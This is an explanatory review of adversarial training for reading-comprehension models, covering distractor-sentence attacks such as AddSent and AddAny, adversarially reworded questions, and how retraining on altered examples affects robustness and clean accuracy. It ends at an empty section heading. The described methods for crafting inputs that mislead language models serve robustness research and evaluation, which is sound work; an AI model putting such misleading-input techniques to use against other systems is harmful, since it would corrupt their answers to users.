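# Adversarial training for machine reading comprehension: robustness to reworded and adversarial questions, and its cost in ordinary accuracy

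## What does a reading-comprehension model do, and what would make it robust?

Machine reading comprehension is the task of answering a question from a supplied passage. A model may mark part of the passage, choose from given options, or write its own answer. Adversarial training means training such a model on inputs that researchers have altered to make it fail. Researchers turned to it because models with high benchmark scores often switch to a wrong answer when someone rewords the question or adds a misleading sentence to the passage. Most of the controlled experiments date from 2017 to 2022 and used three models that are small by present standards: BiDAF, a network built for reading comprehension; BERT, a general language model that Google pre-trained on unlabelled text; and RoBERTa, a later version of BERT with more pre-training.

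### From a passage to an answer

In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) give an example passage that defines precipitation as condensed water vapour that falls under gravity, then lists its main forms and describes how drops grow. The answer to the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". The sentence containing the answer does not use the word "causes", so a reader has to work out that "under" refers to a cause and not a place.

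An extractive model treats the answer as a span, an unbroken run of words in the passage. It assigns every passage word two probabilities, one for being the first word of the answer and one for being the last. In BiDAF, which Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*, the network first builds a vector for each passage word that also reflects the question, and an output layer turns these vectors into the two sets of probabilities. The training loss is the negative log-likelihood of the true positions:

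$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log p^{\text{start}}_i(s_i) + \log p^{\text{end}}_i(e_i)\right]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, N is the number of training examples, and s and e are the positions where the true answer starts and ends. Suppose the model gives "gravity" a probability of 0.8 as the start and 0.5 as the end. The loss on that question is −log 0.8 − log 0.5, or about 0.92. If both probabilities were 0.99, the loss would be about 0.02. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss across the whole dataset. To answer a new question, the model considers every pair of positions in which the end does not come before the start, and picks the pair with the highest product of start and end probabilities.

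*BERT* (2018) describes a simpler version of this design. The question and the passage go into the network as one sequence, and the network returns a vector for each word. Fine-tuning adds only two new vectors, one for the answer's start and one for its end. The dot product of the start vector with a word's vector gives that word's start score, and a softmax, which turns scores into positive numbers that sum to one, converts these scores to probabilities. The loss has the same form as BiDAF's, and in both models it depends only on the probability given to the correct positions. A network that finds "gravity" because the nearby words "precipitation" and "falls" also occur in the question, in the same or similar form, therefore gets the same loss as one that has captured the causal relation.

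Multiple-choice models score options instead of positions. In *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2019) combined the passage and question with each option separately and had BERT score each combination. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and the loss is the negative log-probability of the correct option. A generative model, the kind behind current chatbots, writes its answer one word piece at a time, and its usual loss is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the word pieces in the reference answer. The answer need not come from the passage, so the model can also draw on facts stored in its weights.

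Three datasets recur in the experiments. SQuAD 1.1 has more than 107,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about paragraphs from Wikipedia, and the answer to each is a span of the paragraph. SQuAD 2.0, which Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) presented in *Know What You Don't Know*, adds 53,775 questions that look answerable but have no answer in the paragraph. RACE (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) has 97,687 four-option questions on 27,933 passages from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18.

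### Exact match, F1 and clean accuracy

SQuAD scores answers with two measures, both of which ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". An answer scores 1 on exact match if it is identical to one of the reference answers and 0 otherwise. F1 gives credit for words shared with the reference, regardless of their order. It combines precision, the share of the model's words that occur in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that the model produced. If a question has several reference answers, the best F1 counts. The benchmark score on each measure is the average over all questions.

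Rajpurkar and colleagues mention a pair of human answers that shows the difference: "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Take the short one as the model's answer and the long one as the only reference. Exact match is 0. Without the article the reference has four words, and the model's answer has two, both of them in the reference. Precision is therefore 2/2 = 1 and recall is 2/4 = 0.5, and

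$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.5} \approx 0.67$$

If another annotator had marked just "monsoon trough", the model's answer would get full marks on both measures. So a model can gain a point or two in exact match by starting or ending its answers at slightly different words, without finding the right sentence any more often.

On SQuAD 2.0 a model may also abstain. On an unanswerable question, abstaining scores 1 and any other response scores 0. Rajpurkar and colleagues point out that a system that always abstained would reach 48.9 F1 on their test set. RACE uses plain accuracy, the percentage of questions answered correctly, and random guessing scores about 25. Clean accuracy is the score on the unaltered benchmark, in whichever measure that benchmark uses. A score of 60 means something different on each dataset, so comparisons across datasets or measures are not worth much.

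By late 2018, clean accuracy on SQuAD 1.1 no longer separated models from people. The best ensemble in *BERT* reached 87.4 exact match and 93.2 F1 on the test set, against 82.3 and 91.2 for humans, though the human scores come from one person's answers and are probably too low. In building SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues traced part of this success to the dataset. Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer in the paragraph, so a model can succeed by picking the span that seems most related to the question, without checking whether the text supports it. The strongest architecture they tested had scored 85.8 F1 on SQuAD 1.1. Trained and tested on SQuAD 2.0, it scored 66.3, while people scored 89.5.

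### Oversensitivity and overstability

A model is oversensitive if its answer changes when the wording changes but the meaning does not. Gan and Ng (2019) give an example in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, using a passage that said subscriber growth had flattened elsewhere in Europe. Asked "What was happening to subscriber numbers in other areas of Europe?", the model correctly answered "flattened". When "happening to" was changed to "going on with", it answered "growth", nearly the opposite.

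Generative models have this fault too. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B, a small generative model, gives wrong answers to some paraphrases that keep the question's meaning. These paraphrases were similar in length and grammatical complexity to the ones that caused no errors, so harder sentences alone do not explain the failures. The questions come from SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions without passages, so this is evidence about rewording in general more than about reading.

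Overstability is a model's failure to distinguish texts that differ in meaning. In an example from *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017), an ensemble of BiDAF models was given a paragraph about the Super Bowl and a question about which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. It correctly answered John Elway. After Jia and Liang appended a sentence saying that a quarterback named Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV, the ensemble switched its answer to Jeff Dean. A sentence like this, which resembles the question but does not answer it, is a distractor.

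The term refers to the model's treatment of the two sentences, which stayed too stable even though its answer changed. The model should have distinguished "Champ Bowl XXXIV" from "Super Bowl XXXIII", and a jersey number from an age, but the shared words outweighed those differences. The unanswerable questions of SQuAD 2.0 exploit the same weakness without changing the passage. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling without naming it, then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, and the question asks what the 1937 treaty was called. Crowdworkers recorded a tempting wrong answer for each such question, in this case the Bald Eagle Protection Act. About half of the systems' wrong answers on these questions matched the tempting one exactly, as did about half of people's wrong answers.

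The remedies for oversensitivity and overstability conflict. Training against oversensitivity should teach a model to keep its answer when a question is reworded, while training against overstability should teach it that a small change in wording can change the question's meaning. Reducing oversensitivity is not enough on its own, since a model that ignored the question and always chose the first noun in the passage would never be oversensitive but would be useless.

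The size of a wording change does not show whether it is harmless. In SQuAD 2.0, one sentence credits the extinction of the dinosaurs with the spread of the rainforest, and a question asks which extinction led to the rainforest's decline. The question has no answer, but replacing "decline" with "spread" would give it one. That changes only one word, fewer than Gan and Ng changed in their harmless rewording.

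Words that aren't interchangeable can also have similar embeddings, the vectors of numbers by which a model represents words or word pieces. Jia and Liang built their distractors partly by swapping names and numbers for near neighbours in this vector space, such as "ABC" for "NBC". The two names are close because they appear in similar contexts, but a statement that is true of one broadcaster may be false of the other. Training a model to ignore every small movement in this space could therefore teach it to confuse them.

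Even so, most work has dealt with one fault at a time. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) calls the two faults fickleness and obstinacy, and claims to be the first study of the trade-off between them in language processing. *Improving Lexical Embeddings for Robust Question Answering* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) also tries to fix both at once, in BERT.

### Two procedures under one name

Some researchers use "adversarial training" to mean adding altered texts to the training data. They write or generate a new question, or insert a sentence into the passage, keep the correct answer attached, and train on the result along with the originals. The altered example is ordinary language, so a person can check it. According to Jia and Liang, the check should establish that a human would still judge the attached answer correct and that the new example stays in some sense close to the old one.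 Checking takes labour. For each distractor sentence they drafted automatically, five crowdworkers corrected the grammar and three more removed sentences that were still ungrammatical or contradicted the true answer.

Others leave the words alone and alter their embeddings during training. At each step, Yang and colleagues use the gradient of the loss to estimate which small change to the input's embeddings would raise the loss most, then train on the original and altered versions together. The altered vectors usually don't match any actual word, so nobody can read the altered input and judge whether the answer still fits. The method relies instead on a limit on the size of the change. Its purpose is also different, because Yang and colleagues mainly wanted better performance in general and treated resistance to distractors as a separate question.

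One objective covers both procedures. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set it out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a paper on image classifiers. In words: for each training example, find the permitted alteration on which the model does worst, then adjust the weights to make the loss on those worst cases as small as possible. In a notation that also suits text,

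$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

where x is the passage with its question, y the correct answer, L the loss, and S(x) the set of permitted alterations of x. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. For embeddings, S(x) contains all vectors within a small distance of the original ones; for text it might contain every acceptable rewording of the question, or the passage with any one of a thousand distractors at the end.

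For reading comprehension, most of the difficulty is in defining the set S(x). The formula keeps the answer y fixed while x changes, so it makes sense only if y is correct for everything in the set. If S(x) also includes questions with a different answer, training penalizes the model for responding to the difference, which is likely to make it overstable. If the set is too narrow, the model may do well on everything inside it and still fail on other kinds of alteration. Mądry and colleagues state that a low worst-case loss guarantees resistance only to the permitted attacks.

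In practice, methods can at best approximate the inner step. With embeddings, the gradient points towards a bad case, though not necessarily the worst one. Text changes in discrete steps, so a method that alters words has to try candidates and keep the most damaging. Many text methods skip this search and add altered examples prepared in advance without using the model, which makes them closer to ordinary data augmentation than to the min-max formula.

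The formula also allows clean accuracy to fall. The original input normally belongs to S(x), so a model that handled every permitted alteration well would handle the original well too. Real models don't achieve this, and when capacity or data is limited, the weights that do best on the worst cases may not be the ones that do best on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues add the loss on the clean input to the loss on the altered one, which makes a drop in clean accuracy less likely but does not rule it out.

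A method passes if its model scores higher on altered inputs than the same model trained in the ordinary way, and no lower on the original ones. Jia and Liang's two scores are easy to compare because their adversarial accuracy is the usual average F1, computed after an attack has altered the test examples. A method that gains ten points on examples with distractors but loses five on the original benchmark fails, even if the trade seems worthwhile. A method that raises both scores by two points passes, but a general improvement in the model would explain this result just as well as greater robustness would.

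## How do models fail on distractors and reworded questions?

### Turning a question into a distractor

Jia and Liang's main attack, AddSent, builds a distractor by changing what the question asks and stating an invented answer to the changed version. Their worked example uses the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

A program first replaces the question's nouns and adjectives with their antonyms in WordNet, a dictionary database, and its names and numbers with the nearest word of the same part of speech in a space of word vectors. Here "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". The program then picks a fake answer of the same type as the true one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and gave each a single stock answer. The true answer here is a proper noun with no more specific label, so the fake answer is "Central Park". About 50 hand-written rules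 turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

Many of these raw statements are clumsy, so crowdworkers correct and vet them, leaving up to five approved versions per question. Jia and Liang add one version to the end of the paragraph rather than the middle, where it might separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to. The question and its correct answer do not change.

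AddSent tries every approved version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. AddOneSent picks an approved version at random without consulting the model, so all models are tested on the same sentence. AddAny doesn't require grammatical text. It starts with ten random common words and changes them one at a time, drawing candidates from 20 other common words and the words of the question, and keeps whichever candidate lowers the model's expected F1 most. This can take thousands of queries for one example and requires access to the model's probabilities. AddCommon runs the same search without the question's words.

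### What the added sentences did to scores

On 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set, AddSent cut the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4. Even the most robust model, Mnemonic Reader, scored below 47. AddOneSent, which does not search against the model, cut the average to about 47, roughly three-quarters of the drop that AddSent caused.

BiDAF's score fell from 75.5 to 45.7 with AddOneSent, 41.7 with AddCommon, 34.3 with AddSent and 4.8 with AddAny. AddAny mostly finds the weak points of one particular network, whereas AddSent's sentences also mislead networks that weren't used to choose them. When Jia and Liang ran AddAny against Match-LSTM, another reading network, and gave the resulting strings of words to BiDAF, BiDAF scored 57.1. When they did the same with AddSent, it scored 40.3.

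The errors suggest that the models rely on word matching. When Jia and Liang added a distractor sentence that made one of their four main models change a correct answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer came from the distractor 96.6% of the time. A BiDAF ensemble was more likely to stay correct when the question repeated a phrase from the original paragraph. Of the questions it still answered correctly, 41.5% shared four consecutive words with the paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. It also did better on short questions. Changing one word of a short question removes a larger share of its overlap with the distractor than changing one word of a long question does.

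People had far less trouble than the models, with an F1 of 92.6 on the original examples and 89.2 on AddOneSent. Their F1 fell to 79.5 on AddSent, but this overstates the effect of the distractors. AddSent takes the worst result from up to five versions of each example. A different group of three people answered each version, so with five groups, someone was likely to make a mistake. Only 27.3% of the human errors came from the added sentence. The fairest comparison is therefore on AddOneSent, where people lost 3.4 points and the models lost about 29.

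### Rewording the question

Gan and Ng's two test sets leave the passage unchanged. One of them, Para-Q, contains mild rewordings and was built largely automatically. Gan and Ng trained a network to rewrite a question around a suggested word or phrase, using about 630,000 examples from two collections of similar questions. For each SQuAD question, they looked up substitutes for its words and phrases in a paraphrase database and had the network write a version around each substitute. They kept only versions that a separate model scored above 0.95 for similarity. In one question, "incompatible with" became "inconsistent with."

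After the similarity filter, two crowdworkers rated each of 3,000 rewrites for equivalence to the original question and judged 78.1% equivalent. Para-Q includes only rewrites that both raters accepted, with at most one per original question, which left 1,062 questions.

Gan and Ng wrote the 56 Adv-Q questions by hand. They looked for passages containing a wrong answer of the right type, then reworded the question using words that appeared near that wrong answer. One passage says that *Doctor Who* instalments "have been televised since 1963" and that filming for high-definition television (HDTV) started with a special in 2009. The model answered 2009 when asked "In what year did Doctor Who begin being shown in HDTV?", but 1963 when the question was reworded as "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?"

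The table gives F1 for three models with ordinary training. DrQA is a reading network from 2017.

| Model | Para-Q, original wording | Para-Q, reworded | Adv-Q, original wording | Adv-Q, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.78 | 87.63 | 89.31 | 63.18 |
| DrQA | 76.25 | 74.25 | 81.02 | 48.94 |
| BiDAF | 76.85 | 73.51 | 81.55 | 38.30 |

BERT was much more accurate than BiDAF and DrQA on the original questions, but it was no steadier under mild rewording. It lost 3.15 points on Para-Q, about as much as BiDAF and more than DrQA. On Adv-Q, BERT lost 26.13 points and BiDAF lost 43.25. BERT's exact matches on Adv-Q fell from 46 out of 56 to 32, which is a large drop on a very small sample.

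The Adv-Q failures are by definition cases of oversensitivity, but they seem to have the same cause as the AddSent failures. The passage about *Doctor Who* already contains a distractor, and the reworded question shares more words with that distractor than the original question did. So a model that relies on shared words can look oversensitive on one test and overstable on another.

### Altering passages and options

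In multiple-choice tests, the answer options can be altered as well as the passage and question. Si, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, built AdvRACE, a set of four altered versions of the 4,934 test questions in RACE. The first version, a variant of AddSent, inserts two sentences at random points in the passage. A program makes each sentence by changing the meaning of the question and combining it with a different wrong option. In a story about a boy who wants a skateboard park, one inserted sentence reads "Larkin was trying to dissuade Mr. Lyons to beautify the neighbourhood." The second version swaps neighbouring letters in important words, as in "skateborad". The other two change only the wrong options, replacing them with phrases from the passage in one version and with options written by a language model in the other.

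Si and colleagues also tried replacing words and paraphrasing the passage, but left both out of the benchmark. The table shows accuracy for three of the four models they tested, including ALBERT, a later variant of BERT. The last column gives the share of 50 sampled questions that annotators considered readable and answerable.

| Test set | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original RACE | 68.5 | 83.7 | 86.0 | 100% |
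| Inserted sentences | 25.5 | 62.3 | 69.2 | 98% |
| Swapped letters | 48.8 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 100% |
| Options from the passage | 32.9 | 48.8 | 52.0 | 98% |
| Options from a language model | 56.3 | 68.9 | 70.9 | 98% |
| Word replacement (left out) | 64.2 | 70.7 | 80.5 | not reported |
| Paraphrased passage (left out) | 59.4 | 72.3 | 73.7 | 70% |

Inserting two sentences reduced BERT to the level of random guessing. RoBERTa and ALBERT handled the inserted sentences better and did worst when the wrong options were taken from the passage. Those options make the task itself harder, since choosing between four tempting options is harder than choosing between one good option and three poor ones. Some are also not clearly wrong. In one printed example, the correct reason for a boy's tears is "he failed in the Chinese exam", but a pupil could also defend the option taken from the passage, which mentions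 "zeroes" on his Chinese spelling test. Still, annotators answered 95.9% of the sampled questions in this set correctly, so such cases cannot explain a fall of more than 30 points.

Word replacement, like AddAny, transferred poorly because the attack was tuned to one model. Si and colleagues meant their benchmark to work on any model, but they used a search that picked the replacements most damaging to RoBERTa. RoBERTa lost 13 points, while BERT lost only 4.3 and ALBERT 5.5.

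### When the altered example no longer has its answer

Paraphrasing caused a more serious problem by making some questions unanswerable. After Si and colleagues had a network rewrite the sentences of each passage, annotators found 15 of the 50 sampled questions unanswerable. In 13 of these, the rewritten passage had lost key information, and in the other two it made no sense.

Broken items like these lower a model's score even if the model is perfectly robust. Let q be the share of altered items that are invalid, r the model's score on the valid ones, and g its score on the invalid ones, where it can do little but guess. Then

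$$\text{measured score} = (1-q)\,r + q\,g$$

Suppose that RoBERTa lost nothing on valid paraphrases, so that r is its original 83.7. With q at 0.3 and g at 25, the score from random guessing, the formula gives 66.1. RoBERTa actually scored 72.3, probably because g was above 25. Wrong options can often be ruled out without the passage or question, and a RoBERTa model that Si and colleagues trained on the options alone reached 39.8. With g at 39.8, the formula gives 70.5. Fifty questions are a small sample, but even with q at 0.2 and random guessing, the formula gives 72. Invalid items could therefore account for RoBERTa's entire loss of 11.4 points, so the test cannot show whether RoBERTa is robust to paraphrase.

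The distortion is worse when an alteration changes the question's correct answer. The answer key still has the old answer, so a test meant to measure oversensitivity marks a model correct for overlooking the change, which is overstability.

Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2020), in *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how often altering SQuAD passages changes their meaning. They replaced a quarter of the words with near neighbours in embedding space, or paraphrased every sentence that did not contain the answer, and had people judge a sample of 100 altered passages. The meaning was preserved in 65% of the passages with replaced words and 83% of the paraphrased ones. In one physics passage, "microscopic conservative forces" became "insects conservative troops".

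Ordinary paraphrasing did not cause many more model errors, so the paper also tested a targeted version. This attack deletes each word of the passage in turn to find the five that matter most to the model's answer, then generates paraphrases that avoid those five. On 1,000 SQuAD questions, it lowered F1 from 89.96 to 84.55. That figure is in doubt, because removing the words a model relies on will often remove the evidence for the answer too. In the paper's own example, the question is "Who led the Broncos with 105 receptions?", and the original passage says that Demaryius Thomas did. The paraphrase has Thomas "leading a team of 1,304 yards and six touchdowns" and no longer mentions 105 receptions. The model switched to another player, which was counted as a failure even though the passage no longer contained the fact that the question asks about.

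Distractors avoid most of this trouble because the text that supports the answer stays in place. Jia and Liang checked 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's AddSent failures by hand and found one in which the new sentence could pass for an answer, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which hardly changes the meaning. With an error rate of about 1% in the examples, model errors account for almost all of AddSent's 39-point drop. Two raters checked Para-Q's rewordings, but the drop there is only 2 to 3 points, so a few bad rewordings that both raters missed would matter more.

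Recent test sets tend to rely on automatic checks. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) requires that an automatic test finds that the original input follows from the reworded one, and that a language model judges the answer to be unchanged. These checks are practical for large test sets and probably remove the crudest errors, but Gan and Ng's raters rejected about a fifth of the paraphrases that had passed an automatic filter, so some human checking is still worthwhile.

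### Large language models

In 2025 and 2026 researchers tested large language models on edited passages, irrelevant paragraphs and reworded questions. None of these tests used AddSent or Para-Q, so their results can't be compared directly with those of BERT or BiDAF. The recent AddSent scores, in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026), come from ELECTRA, a small model similar to BERT. Before any robustness training, the 14-million-parameter version fell from 78.16 exact match to 53.99 on AddSent, and the 110-million-parameter version fell from 85.46 to 68.90. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2017 either, because they measure exact match instead of F1. One breakdown of the test items also adds up to 3,560, which suggests that the scores average over several distractors per question instead of taking the worst.

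The closest test of large models with a supplied passage uses ordinary Wikipedia edits. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) replaced SQuAD passages with later versions of the same Wikipedia paragraphs, keeping questions whose reference answers still occurred in the text. None of sixteen older BERT-style models lost more than 1% of its F1 on SQuAD 1.1 after the edits. The researchers then selected 234 questions to concentrate those models' errors and gave them to newer systems, counting any response that contained a reference answer as correct. GPT-4o fell from 93.16% on the original passages to 85.9% on the edited ones, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, fell from 87.61% to 73.93%.

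So the failures of older models carry over to newer ones to some extent, but GPT-4o's drop was 17 questions in a set of 234 chosen to be hard. Some questions in the set may also be invalid. In a related sample of 210 edited SQuAD 2.0 passages on which older models had failed, annotators found 86% valid. If 14% of the 234 questions were invalid, that would be about 33 questions, more than enough to account for GPT-4o's drop.

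Irrelevant text can do more damage. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) reports an experiment with HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining two passages. With eight non-supporting paragraphs added, editing the internals of four open models raised their exact-match scores by 20 to 34 points. The unedited models had therefore missed many answers that they could produce from the same text. But on a set of medical questions, adding one unrelated abstract improved the accuracy of Pythia, one of the four models, and the edit then lowered it by 9 points.

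Most of the recent evidence on reworded questions comes from tests without a passage. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) gave 34 language models six wordings of each question from six multiple-choice benchmarks, the original and five paraphrases by GPT-4o mini. On average, the models chose at least two different answers for 15 to 30% of the questions, and RACE was among the benchmarks with the least consistent answers. However, the printed prompt includes the question and options but not the passage. Without the passage, a RACE question tests guessing more than reading, and people might change their answers too. Lunardi and colleagues say the paraphrases still need manual checks.

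*Hallucination-R1* finds that stronger models usually make fewer errors on any single paraphrase but can still fail on the worst of several. It counts a failure only when a judge considers the reworded question equivalent to the original. Systems that fetch their own passages also score lower on rewritten questions, according to *Out of Style* (2025). The search may be the cause, since a new wording can bring back different passages.

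Average scores can hide much of this instability because gains on some questions offset losses on others. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased factual and mathematical questions. Overall accuracy usually changed only modestly, but the share of questions on which a model switched between right and wrong answers reached more than 23%. BERT's loss of 3.15 points on Para-Q is also a net figure, so rewording may well have changed its answers on a larger share of questions.

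## Does training on distractor sentences protect against new distractors?

Jia and Liang tried defending BiDAF against AddSent by training it on examples that already contained distractors. Paying crowdworkers to correct a distractor for every SQuAD training question would have cost too much, so they used the sentences AddSent generated, uncorrected. They trained one BiDAF model from scratch on the original and altered examples, and a control model on the original examples alone.

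The retrained model scored 70.4 F1 on AddSent, 35.6 points above the control's 34.8. Its clean F1 was 75.1, only 0.7 points below the control's. Jia and Liang then tested both models on AddSentMod, which changes two details of the attack. It puts the distractor at the start of the paragraph instead of the end, and it uses different fake answers, so a false statement about a person names Charles Babbage where AddSent would name Jeff Dean. On AddSentMod the retrained model scored 39.2, only 4.9 points above the control's 34.3.

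### What the retrained model could have learned

In the altered training examples, the distractor was always the last sentence. A model could therefore reduce its loss by giving low probabilities to the words of the last sentence, whatever they were. It could also memorise the fake answers, because AddSent has just one for each type of answer. A model that never answers "Jeff Dean" will resist many distractors without comparing them with the question. Jia and Liang suggest that BiDAF had learned both shortcuts.

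Clean F1 fell by only 0.7 points, which suggests that the model learned to ignore the last sentence mainly when it also contained a familiar fake answer. The answer is sometimes in the last sentence of an ordinary paragraph, so a model that ignored every last sentence should have lost more.

Reading-comprehension models pick up position cues easily, even without distractors. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied training sets in which the answer always lies in the same sentence position, such as the first sentence of every passage. BERT scored 37.48% after training on one such set, drawn from SQuAD. Its score rose to 81.64% when Ko and colleagues combined its predictions during training with the known distribution of answer positions, so the model had less to gain from learning the positions itself.

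### Varying the position and the fake answer

Wang and Bansal removed both shortcuts from the training data in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018). Their program, AddSentDiverse, builds a distractor as AddSent does but inserts it at a random point in the passage. When the distractor always comes at the end, the true answer is never in the last sentence, which gives the model a reliable cue. Random insertion keeps the distribution of true answer positions, counted from either end, nearly identical to that in ordinary SQuAD passages.

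Wang and Bansal varied the fake answers by sorting all the answers in the SQuAD training set by type and drawing a random one of the right type for each distractor. This makes the pool of fake answers far larger. Every fake answer is also the correct answer to some other training question, so a model that learned to reject it everywhere would get that question wrong.

They tested the method on a version of BiDAF extended with ELMo, a set of word vectors that depend on context. In January 2018, this was the third-best single model on the SQuAD leaderboard. Altered examples made up 20% of the training data. The tests included AddSent, AddSentMod, and versions of AddSent with the distractor moved to the front of the passage or to a random place. On every altered set, the score is the worst result over several versions of each example.

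| Training data | Clean | AddSent | Moved to front | Random place | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

AddSent training gave the best result on AddSent, but its advantage mostly vanished when the same distractors were moved to the front. AddSentDiverse training gave nearly the same score on all four altered sets. It lowered clean F1 by 1.16 points, slightly more than the 0.89 points lost with AddSent training.

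The table also shows how much each shortcut mattered. The model trained on AddSent lost 27.6 points when the distractor moved from the end to the front, and 5.1 more when the fake answers changed too. When the distractor was placed at random, 77% of the model's errors were still answers taken from the distractor.

Wang and Bansal confirmed the importance of placement by training four models on AddSentDiverse sentences that differed only in where they went.

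| Position in training | Distractor at end | Distractor at front |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 60.22 | 79.81 |
| End | 79.54 | 51.96 |
| Middle | 74.74 | 74.33 |
| Random | 76.33 | 77.38 |

The most informative model was trained only with distractors in the middle of passages, yet it scored above 74 both when they were at the beginning and when they were at the end. A rule about position cannot explain this, so the model must have learned something about the sentences themselves. Varying the fake answers made less difference. On distractors at the beginning, a model trained with a fixed list of fake answers scored 77.37 when the answers were familiar and 73.65 when they were new, while the model trained with varied answers scored 77.45 and 77.06.

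### Adding a dictionary of opposites

AddSent's antonyms are hard to detect from word vectors alone, because antonyms, like synonyms, tend to have similar vectors. Wang and Bansal therefore gave the model two extra yes-or-no inputs for each word of the question and passage. The first indicates whether the other text contains a synonym of the word, according to WordNet, and the second whether it contains an antonym.

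Adding these inputs to AddSentDiverse training raised clean F1 from 83.49 to 84.49, close to the original 84.65, and AddSent F1 from 76.95 to 78.91. Wang and Bansal describe the total improvement on AddSent, from 42.45 to 78.91, as a 36.5% increase, but it is an increase of 36.5 F1 points, or 86% of the original score.

They also argue that the extra inputs improve robustness only when combined with adversarial training. The AddSent scores don't support this, since the inputs added 2.2 points after ordinary training and 2.0 after adversarial training. The combination did recover the lost clean accuracy. The model might gain less on misleading sentences that people wrote without a dictionary, because it used the same dictionary that the attack had used to build the AddSent distractors.

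Most of the remaining errors had little to do with distractors. About 64% of the final model's mistakes on AddSent were on questions it also got wrong without the added sentence. In a third of the mistakes, the model took its answer from the distractor, mostly where the program had swapped a name or where a malformed distractor actually answered the question.

### Attacks outside the training set

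In all of Wang and Bansal's altered test sets, each passage contains one added sentence that restates the question with some words changed. In terms of the min-max formula, AddSentDiverse training samples from a set S(x) that already includes such a sentence at the front of the passage with an unfamiliar fake answer. A high score on AddSentMod therefore shows that the model learned to handle a family of distractors, not just those built in one particular way. This improves on Jia and Liang's result, but misleading text can take many forms outside this family.

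Maharana and Bansal (2020), in *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension*, tested whether training on one type of distractor protects against other alterations. They trained RoBERTa on SQuAD 2.0 plus an AddSentDiverse version of each example, then measured its F1 on the other alterations. For comparison, the last column of the table below gives scores for a model trained on a mixture of six alterations, including all four in the table.

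| Alteration | Ordinary training | With AddSentDiverse | With the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two distractors | 45.31 | 76.52 | 79.44 |
| Answer sentence reworded with synonyms | 71.97 | 77.28 | 76.42 |
| Question reworded | 43.67 | 45.23 | 60.91 |
| Distractor added, answer sentence removed | 77.75 | 70.91 | 91.41 |

AddSentDiverse training carried over well from one distractor to two. It barely helped with reworded questions, which is unsurprising, since learning to reject sentences that resemble the question doesn't prepare a model for a new wording of the question. Some of the reworded questions may also be invalid. A human annotator answered 85.6% of 96 examples correctly across all the alterations.

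AddSentDiverse training made the model worse when the program removed the answer sentence. The model should have abstained because the question no longer had an answer, but the training made it more likely to respond wrongly. The model may have learned to choose the better of two similar sentences, which fails when the passage contains only the bad one. Training on the mixture fixed this fault because the mixture included such cases. It also helped with reworded questions, but it lowered clean F1 from 81.17 to 78.83.

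Maharana and Bansal avoided the loss in F1 on unaltered data by having a program search for the proportions of each alteration that gave the best F1 on the original development set. The best mixture scored 81.71. But their robustness tests used other mixtures, chosen to improve performance on other datasets and languages, so the tests do not show whether this model was also robust.

Training on more kinds of distractors can appear to reduce robustness if the model is tested only on the attack used in the original training. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh trained two sizes of ELECTRA on a mix of 80% ordinary SQuAD examples and 20% AddSent examples. On AddSent, exact match rose by 12.6 points to 66.57 for the small model and by 19.5 points to 88.43 for the larger one. When they added other kinds of distractors to the training data, including negated statements and misleading numbers, the scores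 fell to 63.48 and 86.12. AddSent was their only adversarial test, so they could not tell whether the extra distractors protected against other attacks.

In this experiment, adversarial training lowered the small model's clean exact match by 15.3 points to 62.85 and raised the larger model's by 4.5 points to 89.97. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh conclude that a large enough model avoids the trade-off. But they do not explain how they kept the AddSent training and test examples separate. They also trained on 10,570 SQuAD examples, exactly the number in the SQuAD 1.1 development set. If the training and test data overlapped, both the clean gain and the AddSent gain are too high.

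### Generating distractors from the model's own weaknesses

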